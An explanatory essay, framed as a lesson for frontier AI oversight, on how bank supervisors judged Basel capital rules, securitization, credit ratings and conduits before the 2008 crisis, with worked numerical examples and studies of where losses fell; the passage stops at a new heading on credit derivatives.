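# How financial regulators judged the risks of new instruments before 2008, and what this teaches about frontier AI

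## What bank supervisors had to judge before 2008

Bank supervisors are public officials who check that banks can survive their losses. Between about 1994 and 2007, supervisors in the United States and Europe had to judge three innovations that were spreading quickly. Securitization turned loans into securities, credit default swaps worked much like insurance against a borrower's default, and new capital rules let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Supervisors allowed all three, with conditions. In 2007 and 2008, losses on securities and swaps tied to American home loans ruined several of the largest financial firms, and governments paid to rescue others.

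Like bank supervisors before 2008, officials overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have to judge a fast-changing product that its makers understand better than they do.

### Capital and the 1988 Basel rule

A bank with $1 billion of loans might have raised $920 million from depositors and other lenders and $80 million from shareholders. The $80 million is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. If borrowers fail to repay $50 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to $30 million and everyone else can still get their money back. If losses reach $100 million, the bank owes $20 million more than it owns. The bank has lent out its capital along with the rest of the money rather than keeping it as cash. Capital can absorb losses because the bank never promised to repay it.

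Banks tend to want to hold less capital than supervisors would like. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so bankers regard capital as expensive. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a paper by a working group of supervisors and central bank economists, observes that a bank will naturally see a capital requirement as a kind of tax when it exceeds the level the bank would choose. Depositors do little to press banks to hold more, since deposit insurance gives them little reason to worry about how their bank is run.

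The main international standard came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries founded at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made members fear that the big international banks were running down their capital just as their risks grew. Members also wanted to stop differences in national rules from giving some countries' banks a competitive advantage. The committee responded with *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I.

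Under Basel I a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, the percentage of the asset's value that counts. It adds up the results and needs capital of at least 8% of the total. At least half of that capital has to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. For $100 million of lending the sums come out like this:

| Borrower | Risk weight | Amount that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
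| Government of a rich country | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Bank in a rich country | 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
| Homeowners, against their homes | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Private company | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |

"Rich country" here means, roughly, a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The committee left a few choices to national authorities, such as whether to use a 10% weight for some public bodies.

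Banks must also hold capital against promises to lend. For a credit line, which a company may or may not draw on, the bank first multiplies the amount by a conversion factor of 50% if the promise runs for more than a year, or 0% if it runs for a year or less. A two-year credit line of $100 million to a company therefore requires $4 million of capital, and a 364-day line requires none. The committee reasoned that short promises generally carry little risk.

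The committee deliberately kept the number of weights small and conceded that they involved "broad-brush judgements". Home loans got half the weight of company loans because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries". That record was evidence about past lending on past terms, though the committee did ask supervisors to restrict the lower weight to loans that met strict standards. The committee did not derive the 8% from any calculation of how often a bank should be allowed to fail. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Greenspan (1998), pointed out this weakness ten years later in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*.

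At first the rule seems to have done much of what its designers wanted. The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from the rule and how much from investors, who could now compare banks more easily.

### Why safe loans left the banks' books

Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a very sound company. Its own analysts estimate that $1 million of capital is plenty, but the rule requires $8 million. If shareholders expect 15% a year on their money and lenders accept 5%, each $1 million the bank raises from shareholders instead of lenders costs it an extra $100,000 a year. The surplus $7 million therefore costs $700,000 a year, or 0.7% of the loan. A sound company has no reason to pay a bank that much extra, because it can borrow from investors by selling bonds. The bank is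 left with a loan that will almost certainly be repaid but earns its shareholders too little.

If the bank instead lends the $100 million to a shaky company, its analysts would want $30 million of capital, but the rule still requires only $8 million.

Greenspan reported that large banks' own capital allocations for company loans ranged from less than 1% to well over 30%. When required capital doesn't reflect such differences, a bank has a strong reason to move safe loans off its books and keep risky ones. Supervisors call this regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring a position so that required capital falls while the risk stays about the same.

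Greenspan saw some benefit in arbitrage, which acted as a safety valve where the 8% minimum was far too high for a safe kind of lending. Without it, banks might have dropped the business. But he also saw that it could make the official ratios misleading. A bank that held 12% capital would pass as well capitalized even if its own analysis called for 15%. If banks took arbitrage to its extreme, the only loans left on their books would be those that needed more than 8%. In a speech four days later, the Federal Reserve (1998) blamed the flat minimum for an "avalanche of financial innovations" that banks used to evade the standard or exploit it. So American supervisors understood the incentive, and said so in public, nearly ten years before the crisis.

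### Securitization, credit default swaps and risk models

A bank could instead split the same $100 million into 100 loans of $1 million each, all to sound companies. In a securitization, the bank sells the loans to a separate company that exists only to own them, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The securities are divided into slices, or tranches, that take losses in order, starting from the bottom. Suppose the bottom tranche is $4 million, the middle one $6 million and the top one $90 million. If five borrowers default and each repays 40 cents on the dollar, the pool loses $3 million, all of it from the bottom tranche. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing until the seventeenth default. A rating agency might well grade that tranche AAA, its highest rating. Bankers later carved out a "super-senior" tranche that ranked above the AAA one. They also pooled bonds, loans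 and tranches of earlier deals and divided the pool into new tranches, creating the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

If outside investors buy every tranche, the risk leaves the bank along with the loans, but banks often kept some of the risk. Suppose the bank kept the bottom $4 million. It would still bear the first $4 million of losses, which in most years would be all of them. The American version of the rule required a dollar of capital for each dollar kept this way, so the bank's requirement would fall from $8 million to $4 million.

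Jackson and colleagues worked through a similar case. A bank has $200 of loans and $24 of capital, a ratio of 12%. It sells $42 of the loans to a separate company and lends that company $2, which will absorb the first losses. The bank's official ratio rises to 13.9% (the remaining $22 of capital divided by the remaining $158 of loans), although it has shed very little risk. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitized assets outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to over a quarter of their loans. Besides regulatory arbitrage, banks used securitization to get cheaper and more varied funding, and the working group thought such reasons fully explained many deals.

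A bank can also keep the loans and pass on the risk. It can buy a credit default swap on one of the 100 loans, say $1 million to a steel company, by paying another firm perhaps $5,000 a year. If the steel company defaults, the seller of the swap covers the loss, which is $600,000 if the bank recovers 40% of the loan. The seller takes on the loan's risk without lending anything, and the bank loses only if the steel company and the seller both fail. The buyer doesn't have to own the loan, so a fund that expects the steel company to fail can buy the same contract as a bet, and the swaps on one company can add up to more than the company owes. Banks began to trade these contracts in the early 1990s, after the Basel Committee had written its rule. Credit default swaps are derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price or event. The rule's formulas for derivatives covered interest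 rates and currencies because there were few other kinds in the 1980s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Capital; Capital Adequacy Guidelines* (1994).

A bank's internal risk model is a program that estimates how much the bank could lose and how often. For the 100 loans, the bank might assume that each has a 1% chance of default in a year and loses 60% of its value if it defaults. If the loans default independently, five or fewer defaults occur in more than 99.9% of years, and capital of $3 million covers them. Greenspan described 99.9% as a common standard inside large banks. The bank could instead assume that one year in ten is a recession, in which each loan has a 5.5% chance of default, and that the chance in other years is 0.5%. The average is still 1%, but to cover 99.9% of years the bank must now allow for 11 defaults, which requires $6.6 million. A bank whose records come mostly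 from good years has little evidence about which assumption is right.

Supervisors first accepted such models for a bank's trading positions, in the Basel Committee's January 1996 amendment to the rule. The models measured value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. Supervisors moved more slowly on loans. Greenspan thought in 1998 that relying on models for a whole bank would need a great deal more time and work, and two Federal Reserve economists had just listed their doubts about the reliability of loan models. The committee went ahead in June 2004 with Basel II, which let a bank use its own estimates of default risk to set its capital for loans.

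### Who supervised whom

| Body | What it oversaw |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | US banks with a national charter |
| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks, and state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks; it also insures deposits |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings institutions, which mainly make home loans, and their parent companies |
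| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets, brokers and investment banks |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | US futures markets |
| Financial Services Authority (FSA) | British banks, insurers and securities firms |

One large American group could answer to several of these agencies at once. The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup as a holding company, the OCC supervised its main bank and the SEC supervised its brokerage business. The SEC could demand more capital from the big investment banks, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the crisis. In Britain, the FSA took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998.

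The Basel Committee sets standards for banks but does not supervise them. Its members are national authorities that decide by consensus, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Policy development and implementation review* states that their decisions have no legal force. A Basel standard binds a bank only once the bank's own country has adopted it. The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OTS adopted Basel I in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Each country, and sometimes each agency, therefore had some room to decide how the common rule applied to a new instrument.

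### The crisis of 2007 and 2008

In the mid-2000s American lenders made large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records, and banks packaged many of them into securities. House prices then stopped rising and more borrowers fell behind. On April 2, 2007, New Century, a big subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy. On June 7 the investment bank Bear Stearns barred withdrawals from a fund that held mortgage securities, and on July 31 it liquidated two such funds, according to the timeline in the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012).

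The trouble reached Europe on August 9, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their subprime assets. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* gives the same date for the freeze. The European Central Bank immediately offered cheap credit to banks. It then acted together with the central banks of the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to supply cash to the markets, for the first time since the September 2001 attacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

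In March 2008 Bear Stearns itself ran out of lenders, and the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase to buy it. The worst weeks came that autumn, and the US Senate's report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) dates them as follows:

- **September 7:** The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed nearly two-thirds of American home loans by the count in EBSCO's *Financial Institutions and Markets Begin to Collapse*.
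- **September 15:** The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and its rival Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America.
- **September 16:** The Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion credit line to the insurer AIG, a large seller of credit default swaps. Shares in the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund whose customers expected a steady $1 a share, fell below that price.
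- **September 21:** The last two big independent investment banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.
- **September 25:** The savings bank Washington Mutual failed.
- **October 3:** Congress and President Bush approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a rescue fund of $700 billion.
- **October 28:** The government used $125 billion of the fund to buy shares in nine banks.

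Britain announced a rescue plan for its banks on October 8. The same day, six central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, each cut interest rates by half a percentage point, as Benefits Canada reported.

*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, published in January 2011, described the harm the crisis had done to Americans. Some 26 million people were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth. About four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their mortgage payments.

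## How capital rules treated securitization

In the 1990s, American capital rules treated two nearly identical promises very differently. Suppose a bank sold $100 million of company loans and promised the buyers that it would cover the first $10 million of losses. Supervisors call this promise "recourse", and the bank needed $8 million of capital, as if it had never sold the loans. If the bank instead wrote a letter of credit covering the first $10 million of losses on somebody else's $100 million of loans, it needed capital only against the $10 million, or $800,000.

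Banks exploited the gap through conduits, separate companies they set up to buy assets and fund them with short-term debt. A bank could have a conduit lend to its corporate customers and then cover the conduit's first losses with a letter of credit. The bank bore much the same risk as if it had made the loans itself, but held far less capital. The four American bank supervisors described the practice in a joint proposal that the OCC sent to national banks in December 1997. The old rules also ignored a tranche's place in the order of losses. A privately issued mortgage security could get the same 50% risk weight as the mortgages behind it, no matter how many other investors would take losses first.

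### The recourse rule

Supervisors spent eleven years on a replacement. They asked for comments in June 1990 and received about 150 letters. They floated the idea of using credit ratings in 1994, proposed it formally in 1997 with 25 questions attached, and revised the proposal in March 2000. The final version, usually called the recourse rule, appeared on November 29, 2001, in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001). For a tranche of a securitization, the letters that a rating agency had assigned now determined the risk weight:

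| Rating of the tranche | Risk weight | Capital on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |
| Below BB, or no rating | Not set by rating | Up to $100 million |

For the bottom row, a bank generally had to calculate capital on the tranche plus every tranche ranked above it, but never had to hold more capital than the tranche was worth. A thin bottom tranche therefore needed a dollar of capital for each dollar of its value.

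A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages directly, but only $1.6 million to hold $100 million of AAA securities backed by such mortgages. The lower risk weights applied only to securitizations, as supervisors confirmed in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Questions and Answers on the Capital Treatment of Recourse* (2002). A AAA bond issued by an industrial company still carried a 100% risk weight, so $100 million of such bonds needed $8 million of capital, five times as much as the AAA securities.

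The lower figure is easy to defend for a single bank, since other investors absorb losses before the AAA tranche does, but harder to defend for the banking system as a whole. Suppose two banks each own $100 million of mortgages and hold $4 million of capital against them. Each bank securitizes its loans and sells all the tranches to the other: $92 million rated AAA, $4 million rated A, $2 million rated BBB, $1 million rated BB and $1 million with no rating. Each bank now needs about $1.47 million of capital for the AAA tranche, $160,000 for each of the next three and $1 million for the unrated one, or $2.95 million in all. Together the banks still own the same loans, but they need about a quarter less capital. If hedge funds buy the two lowest tranches, each bank's requirement falls to $1.79 million, although the hedge funds absorb only the first $2 million of losses on each pool.

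The final weights were also more lenient than the ones supervisors first proposed. The 1997 proposal gave the 20% weight only to AAA tranches. Under one of its two options, $100 million of AA securities would have required $8 million of capital, compared with $1.6 million under the final rule.

Other parts of the rule were stricter than what came before. Banks that securitized high-interest loans often kept the right to any interest left over after investors were paid and the pool absorbed its losses. They recorded the estimated value of that right as an asset, and in many cases the estimate came from the bank's own model because no market existed for these leftovers. In 1998 supervisors considered limiting some of these assets relative to a bank's capital but decided against it, partly because they saw benefits in banks relying on their own valuation tools. Examiners then found estimates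 that rested on unwarranted assumptions and generated "paper profits", which made banks look better capitalized than they were. The 2001 rule required a dollar of capital for each dollar of most such leftovers. It also capped one volatile type, rights to interest that served as a cushion for investors, at 25% of a bank's core capital. Most firms that commented on the cap opposed it.

Supervisors were less willing to act on another risk they had identified themselves. In securitizations of credit card balances, a clause often requires investors to be repaid early if cardholders start to default, so the bank has to fund new balances just as they turn bad. In 2000 supervisors proposed a capital charge for this risk. Every commenter who addressed the charge opposed it, and the final rule left it out, although supervisors wrote that they "strongly believe" the risk needed attention. They proposed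 another version in 2003 and withdrew it in 2004 to wait for the new Basel standard.

### Why supervisors relied on ratings

Supervisors looked at several ways to measure how risky each tranche was. In the 1997 proposal, they considered writing their own criteria, modeled on those of the rating agencies, or letting banks use their loss records or internal models. Commenters found many faults with these approaches, and by 2000 supervisors had dropped most of them, keeping a limited role for banks' internal ratings, mainly for unrated guarantees to conduits. They explained in the Federal Reserve's *Risk-Based Capital Standards; Recourse and Direct Credit Substitutes* (2000) that they preferred agency ratings because these were relatively objective, widely used, and trusted by investors. They also conceded that ratings had drawbacks as a basis for capital requirements.

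The objectors included Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, which responded to the 1994 notice by warning that regulatory use could corrupt ratings. Issuers pay for their securities' ratings, and an agency has a reason to be strict only because investors rely on the result. If a bank wants a rating only to cut its capital requirement on a tranche it will never sell, no investor relies on the rating, and the agency may be tempted to inflate it. Thomas McGuire of Moody's set out this concern in a 1995 paper subtitled "A Petition to the Gorillas".

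The supervisors accepted the point for tranches that did not trade. In 1997 they proposed that such a tranche should need ratings from two agencies. The ratings would have to be public and use the same criteria as ratings of securities sold to the public, and at least one other tranche in the deal would have to trade. They also asked commenters whether there was evidence that rules based on ratings had already pushed up the ratings of traded securities.

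By 2001 the objections also covered traded securities. Several commenters said that rating agencies did not design ratings to set bank capital, and that the agencies faced a conflict of interest when the bank that held the risk also paid for the rating. The supervisors replied that investors use ratings to make decisions, that this reliance disciplines the agencies, and that the market's trust in ratings justified the supervisors' own trust. They required only one rating for a traded tranche. They also reserved the power to override a rating they thought inappropriate, either for individual tranches or as a general policy.

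That reply depends on investors checking the ratings for themselves, but many of the largest buyers had their own reasons to accept them. The economist Stephen Miller (2023) notes in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* that insurers and pension funds also had regulatory reasons to seek highly rated securities. An insurer that buys a AAA tranche because its own regulator rewards AAA ratings does little to discipline the agency that issued the rating. The market demand that each regulator could point to therefore partly reflected other regulators' rules.

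Evidence about the ratings of complicated securities was also available before 2001. Miller, drawing on earlier histories, describes how investment banks in the mid-1990s built structured notes on Mexican government debt and persuaded agencies to rate them as high-quality investments. Investors lost heavily when the peso's link to the dollar broke, and similar products failed during the Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998. Those notes had concentrated their risk in a few countries, so dealers responded with more varied pools, which seemed to address the problem.

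### Why AAA tranches were fragile

How much pooling protects a senior tranche depends on how likely the bonds are to default together. In a simple example, two bonds each have a 10% chance of default. They are pooled and split into two tranches, so that the junior tranche takes the loss if one bond defaults and the senior tranche loses money only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of loss (10% of 10%). If the bonds always default together, perhaps because both depend on the same local housing market, the chance is 10%. The senior tranche is then ten times as risky, even though the estimate for each bond was right in both cases.

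Between these extremes, the answer depends on the default correlation, which here ranges from 0 for independent bonds to 1 for bonds that always fail together. For two bonds with the same default probability *p* and a correlation of *r*, the chance that both default is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, that is 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.7%. The junior tranche's risk falls as correlation rises. It loses money if either bond defaults, which has a 19% chance when the bonds are independent and a 10% chance when they always fail together. Higher correlation therefore shifts risk from the bottom tranche to the top one without changing the expected number of defaults. The holder of a AAA tranche is exposed above all to correlation, which is the hardest quantity to estimate because joint defaults are rare in good years.

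Pooling tranches and dividing them again, as in a CDO made of mortgage securities, magnifies mistakes in the estimated risk. For example, two senior tranches, each backed by a separate pair of bonds, might each have an estimated 1% chance of loss. If they are pooled and divided in the same way and all defaults are independent, the new senior tranche has a 0.01% chance of loss. But if each bond has a 20% chance of default instead of the estimated 10%, the chance of loss is 4% for each original senior tranche and 0.16% for the new one, which is sixteen times the estimate. If the 10% estimate is right but all four bonds always default together, the new tranche has a 10% chance of loss, a thousand times the estimate.

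Banks built real CDOs this way on a large scale. Miller cites Cordell and colleagues, who counted $641 billion of CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007 and backed by asset-backed securities. Of that, $322 billion was in deals with high-grade collateral, $288 billion in deals built from lower-rated tranches, and $31 billion in CDOs whose pools held tranches of other CDOs.

Standard & Poor's put the chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%. According to the firm's internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share (Nate Silver, *The Signal and the Noise*, 2012). Ordinary AAA mortgage securities did much better. Ospina and Uhlig, cited by Miller, found that privately issued mortgage securities performed relatively well overall and that most losses on the riskier kinds fell on tranches rated below AAA. The AAA rating therefore failed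 mainly in CDOs, the second round of pooling. The recourse rule gave both kinds of AAA security the same 20% risk weight.

In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for the cause inside the rating agencies, drawing on documents and 87 interviews, most of them oral histories. Asset-backed securities and CDOs have much the same structure, but different groups within the agencies evaluated them by different methods. When banks began to build CDOs out of mortgage securities, one group rated the mortgage securities, and another started from those ratings to rate the CDO. Neither group was responsible for tracing the risk from the homeowner to the CDO's top tranches.

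Arrangers could profit from the two stages by buying BBB mortgage tranches, which paid high interest because investors were wary of them, and turning most of the pool into AAA securities that paid less. The arranger and the CDO's other investors shared the difference. MacKenzie argues that this did further damage by driving out careful buyers. Specialist investors had previously bought the lower mortgage tranches and scrutinized the loans, since they would bear the early losses. CDO managers, who bought the same tranches in bulk, largely replaced them. On this account, the system could fail without anyone falsifying a rating, but the account does not rule out the conflict of interest that commenters had raised in 2001, since issuers were paying the agencies throughout.

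### How much the recourse rule mattered

If the 20% weight drew banks into AAA securities, holdings should have risen after 2001 at the banks that cared most about the rule. To identify those banks, Miller used freedom-of-information requests to obtain comment letters on the proposals, 58 from the Federal Reserve and 53 from the OCC. The commenters included Citibank, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and about a dozen others. Miller's *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis*, from the Mercatus Center, reports that among holding companies whose banks had commented, estimated holdings of highly rated tranches affected by the rule rose from about 1% of the portfolio to about 7% in early 2007, while the share at other holding companies stayed near 1%. Both groups cut their holdings of lower-rated tranches, on which the rule had raised the requirement.

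In the 2023 paper, Miller estimated the cost of the exposure by treating a guarantee of a company's debts as an option, a contract that pays out whenever the company's assets are worth less than it owes. The option's value, calculated each quarter, is an estimate of what it would cost to make the company solvent. The estimates for the two groups of companies were similar until the third quarter of 2008, when those for the commenting group rose above the others. The average gap peaked at about $65 billion. Among the types of securities the companies held for trading, only CDOs had a large positive association with the estimated cost.

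It is hard to isolate the effect of the rule by comparing the banks that wrote letters with those that did not. The letter writers were the largest American banks and the most active in securitization, so they might have ended up with more AAA tranches under any rule. Miller discusses a rival account by Erel and colleagues, who describe such holdings as a byproduct of the securitization business. A bank that arranges deals may keep some of the top tranche to reassure buyers, and its staff's familiarity with the product may lead it to buy similar tranches from other banks.

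The timing of CDO issuance gives some support to Miller's argument. Issuance by the big commercial banks, which were subject to the rule, shows a statistical break close to the date supervisors released it, while issuance by the investment banks, which were not, shows no break then. But Miller also reports that CDOs backed by mixed assets such as aircraft leases did badly in the downturn of 2000 to 2002, and that dealers then turned to housing loans as a safer replacement. This shift happened at about the same time as the rule.

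The rule reduced the capital banks had to hold against AAA tranches, and some large banks with the staff to exploit the change bought many more of them. Other banks had the same incentive but hardly responded, and investment banks, which were not subject to the rule, also built up large CDO positions. Capital relief was therefore probably one of several causes of the buildup, and the $65 billion is better read as the gap between two groups of banks than as the cost of the rule.

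Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) ordered US federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. For securitizations, the bank supervisors' capital rules of 2013 provide a formula that starts from the capital the loans would need if a bank held them directly, which is 4% for ordinary mortgages, and raises that figure as borrowers fall behind. If 30% of the loans are seriously overdue, the figure becomes 70% of 4% plus half of 30%, or 17.8%. A bank must hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of a tranche that would bear losses below that level. Above it, the requirement falls quickly to a minimum risk weight of 20%. A sound senior tranche therefore still needs $1.6 million of capital per $100 million, as it did in 2001, but the requirement can now rise as soon as the loans deteriorate, without a downgrade.

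### Conduits and the 2004 rule

A bank could reduce its capital requirement further by keeping the securities in a conduit. A typical conduit bought assets that matured in three to five years and funded them with asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days. It paid off each batch of paper by selling the next. The buyers were mostly money-market funds, which wanted something nearly as safe as cash, so the sponsoring bank promised to provide the money if the conduit could not sell new paper.

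The capital a bank needed depended on what it called its promise to a conduit. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay unless the assets were in default. Supervisors regarded this as protection against a shortage of cash rather than against bad loans. A liquidity guarantee of a year or less required no capital, because the 1988 rule gave short commitments a conversion factor of 0%.

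In practice the two guarantees gave investors nearly the same protection. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks achieved this through the definition of default. Rated assets usually counted as in default when they were downgraded below investment grade, and unrated assets did when the share of overdue loans passed a set threshold. Downgrades and overdue loans build up over months, but half the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could therefore let their paper mature and collect their money from the bank before anyone declared the assets in default.

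A change in accounting rules nearly ended the arrangement. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in similar separate companies, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, began a review. In January 2003 the board issued a standard that would put many conduits on their sponsors' balance sheets, and it revised the standard that December. Without a change to the capital rules, the sponsors would have needed to hold capital against all of those conduits' assets.

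From October 2003, bank supervisors temporarily let sponsors leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations, and in July 2004 they made the exemption permanent. They argued in the OCC's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) that sponsors generally faced limited risk, usually confined to their guarantees. But these guarantees often covered all of a conduit's paper, so the risk could still be large.

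Elsewhere in the same document, the supervisors described the danger quite accurately. A conduit might call on its bank to buy assets "at the first sign of deterioration" in their quality, leaving the bank with the credit risk. They concluded that 0% was too low for short-term lines and proposed 20%. In seven of the 13 letters they received, the writers argued that 20% was too high because banks had lost so little on these lines, and six of those seven letters suggested 5% to 10%. One letter warned that American banks would lose business to foreign ones. The supervisors settled on 10%, adding that recent examinations suggested this was closer to the capital banks set aside for the lines.

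On $10 billion of assets the choices work out as follows:

| How the bank holds the $10 billion | Capital if the assets are company loans | Capital if they are AAA securities |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $800 million | $160 million |
| In a conduit, with a line of more than a year (50%) | $400 million | $80 million |
| In a conduit, with a short line, as proposed in 2003 (20%) | $160 million | $32 million |
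| In a conduit, with a short line, as adopted in 2004 (10%) | $80 million | $16 million |
| In a conduit, with a short line, before 2004 (0%) | $0 | $0 |

A bank that held AAA securities in a conduit needed less capital because of both the rating and the legal form. A loss of 0.16% on the assets would use up the $16 million of capital. Many sponsors also gave a credit guarantee for 5% to 10% of a conduit's assets, which raised the capital they needed. For $10 billion of company loans, a 10% credit guarantee required $80 million and the liquidity line on the remaining $9 billion required $72 million. The total of $152 million was still less than a fifth of what the loans would have required on the balance sheet.

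The supervisors did add a test of asset quality. A line qualified for the low factor only if the bank could not use it to buy assets that were 90 days overdue or, for assets rated at the start, had fallen below investment grade. The supervisors had proposed a 60-day limit but raised it after commenters objected. The test kept banks from using these lines to buy loans that had already failed, but it did little about investors who left before then.

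American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. The exemption did not cover this ratio, and the supervisors refused one commenter's request to extend it. But a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to someone else. The expected loss was tiny because past defaults had been rare. Acharya and colleagues cite an industry estimate of 0.1% of conduit assets, so a bank could remove a $10 billion conduit by selling a note for about $10 million. The bank kept the risk of any larger loss. Most large American sponsors sold such notes, and Bank of America used them in October 2003 to take $8 billion of conduit assets off its books.

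European banks had reached a similar position in a different way. International accounting standards put conduits on their balance sheets, but most national supervisors, with the exceptions of Spain and Portugal, kept treating the assets as off balance sheet when setting capital requirements.

### Where the losses went

Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to save capital or to pass risk to investors, using reports that Moody's published on 938 conduits between 2001 and 2009. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding, and by July the total was about $1.3 trillion. In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the paper and credit guarantees covered 13%. The rest had weaker guarantees. Some let the conduit delay repayment for up to about 60 days, and others covered paper issued by structured investment vehicles, which also issued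 longer-term debt without a guarantee. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74% of the total.

The market's growth closely tracked changes in the rules. It stalled in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and picked up again in late 2004, after the exemption became permanent. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Other things were also changing in those years, so this pattern is only suggestive evidence that the rules drove the growth.

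They looked for evidence of motive by comparing 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. They tested whether a bank's conduit paper, as a percentage of its equity, varied with the ratio of its equity to its total assets. Their main estimate compares each bank with itself over time. When a bank's equity ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its paper with liquidity guarantees was lower by 10.4 percentage points of equity, a large effect against an average of 25.2%. Banks therefore made more use of these guarantees, which saved capital, when they had less equity. The relation with the official risk-based capital ratio was weak, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to hold that ratio up.

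A bank might have liked the conduit business for reasons unrelated to the capital rules. One check is to run the same comparison for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital. That comparison showed no relation. The check is useful but not very powerful, because paper with credit guarantees averaged only 1.8% of equity at these banks, which left little variation to measure.

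The run began on August 9, 2007, the day BNP Paribas froze its funds. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight paper went from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. By December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Conduits with weaker guarantees lost far more of their funding than those with liquidity guarantees, which did not differ significantly from those with credit guarantees. Investors evidently regarded liquidity and credit guarantees as equivalent, although the capital rules treated them differently.

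The study then examined who bore the losses. Through December 2008, no conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee defaulted on its commercial paper. Defaults reached 7.4% of the paper whose repayment a conduit could delay and 16.6% of the paper from structured investment vehicles. Overall, 97.5% of the paper was repaid in full. Conduits did not publish their losses, so the study assumed loss rates. If the assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion. At 15%, the figures are $204 billion and $5.2 billion. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the split between banks and investors is based on repayment records.

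Shareholders seem to have learned about the exposure late. Among 88 listed banks, those with more conduit paper relative to equity did no worse on the stock market in any month from January to July 2007. In the three days around August 9, the stock of a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a bank with none, and over all of August it lost 2.3 points more. The effect is modest, possibly because investors still had not understood the guarantees.

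The authors estimate, from the few banks that reported the figures, that conduits earned revenue of about 0.1% of assets a year, or $10 million on a $10 billion conduit. If the bank had needed 8% capital against the assets, and shareholders had expected an annual return 5 percentage points higher than lenders did, the extra cost would have been 0.4% of assets a year, or $40 million. The conduit would then have lost $30 million a year. The authors conclude that conduits would not have been worthwhile under the ordinary capital rule.

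Their calculation assumes a 100% risk weight, which fits company loans. For AAA securities, the recourse rule's 20% weight cuts the extra cost to 0.08%, or $8 million, and the same conduit would have roughly broken even on the bank's own balance sheet. The rule had already removed most of the cost that a conduit for those securities was supposed to avoid.

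## How supervisors judged credit derivatives

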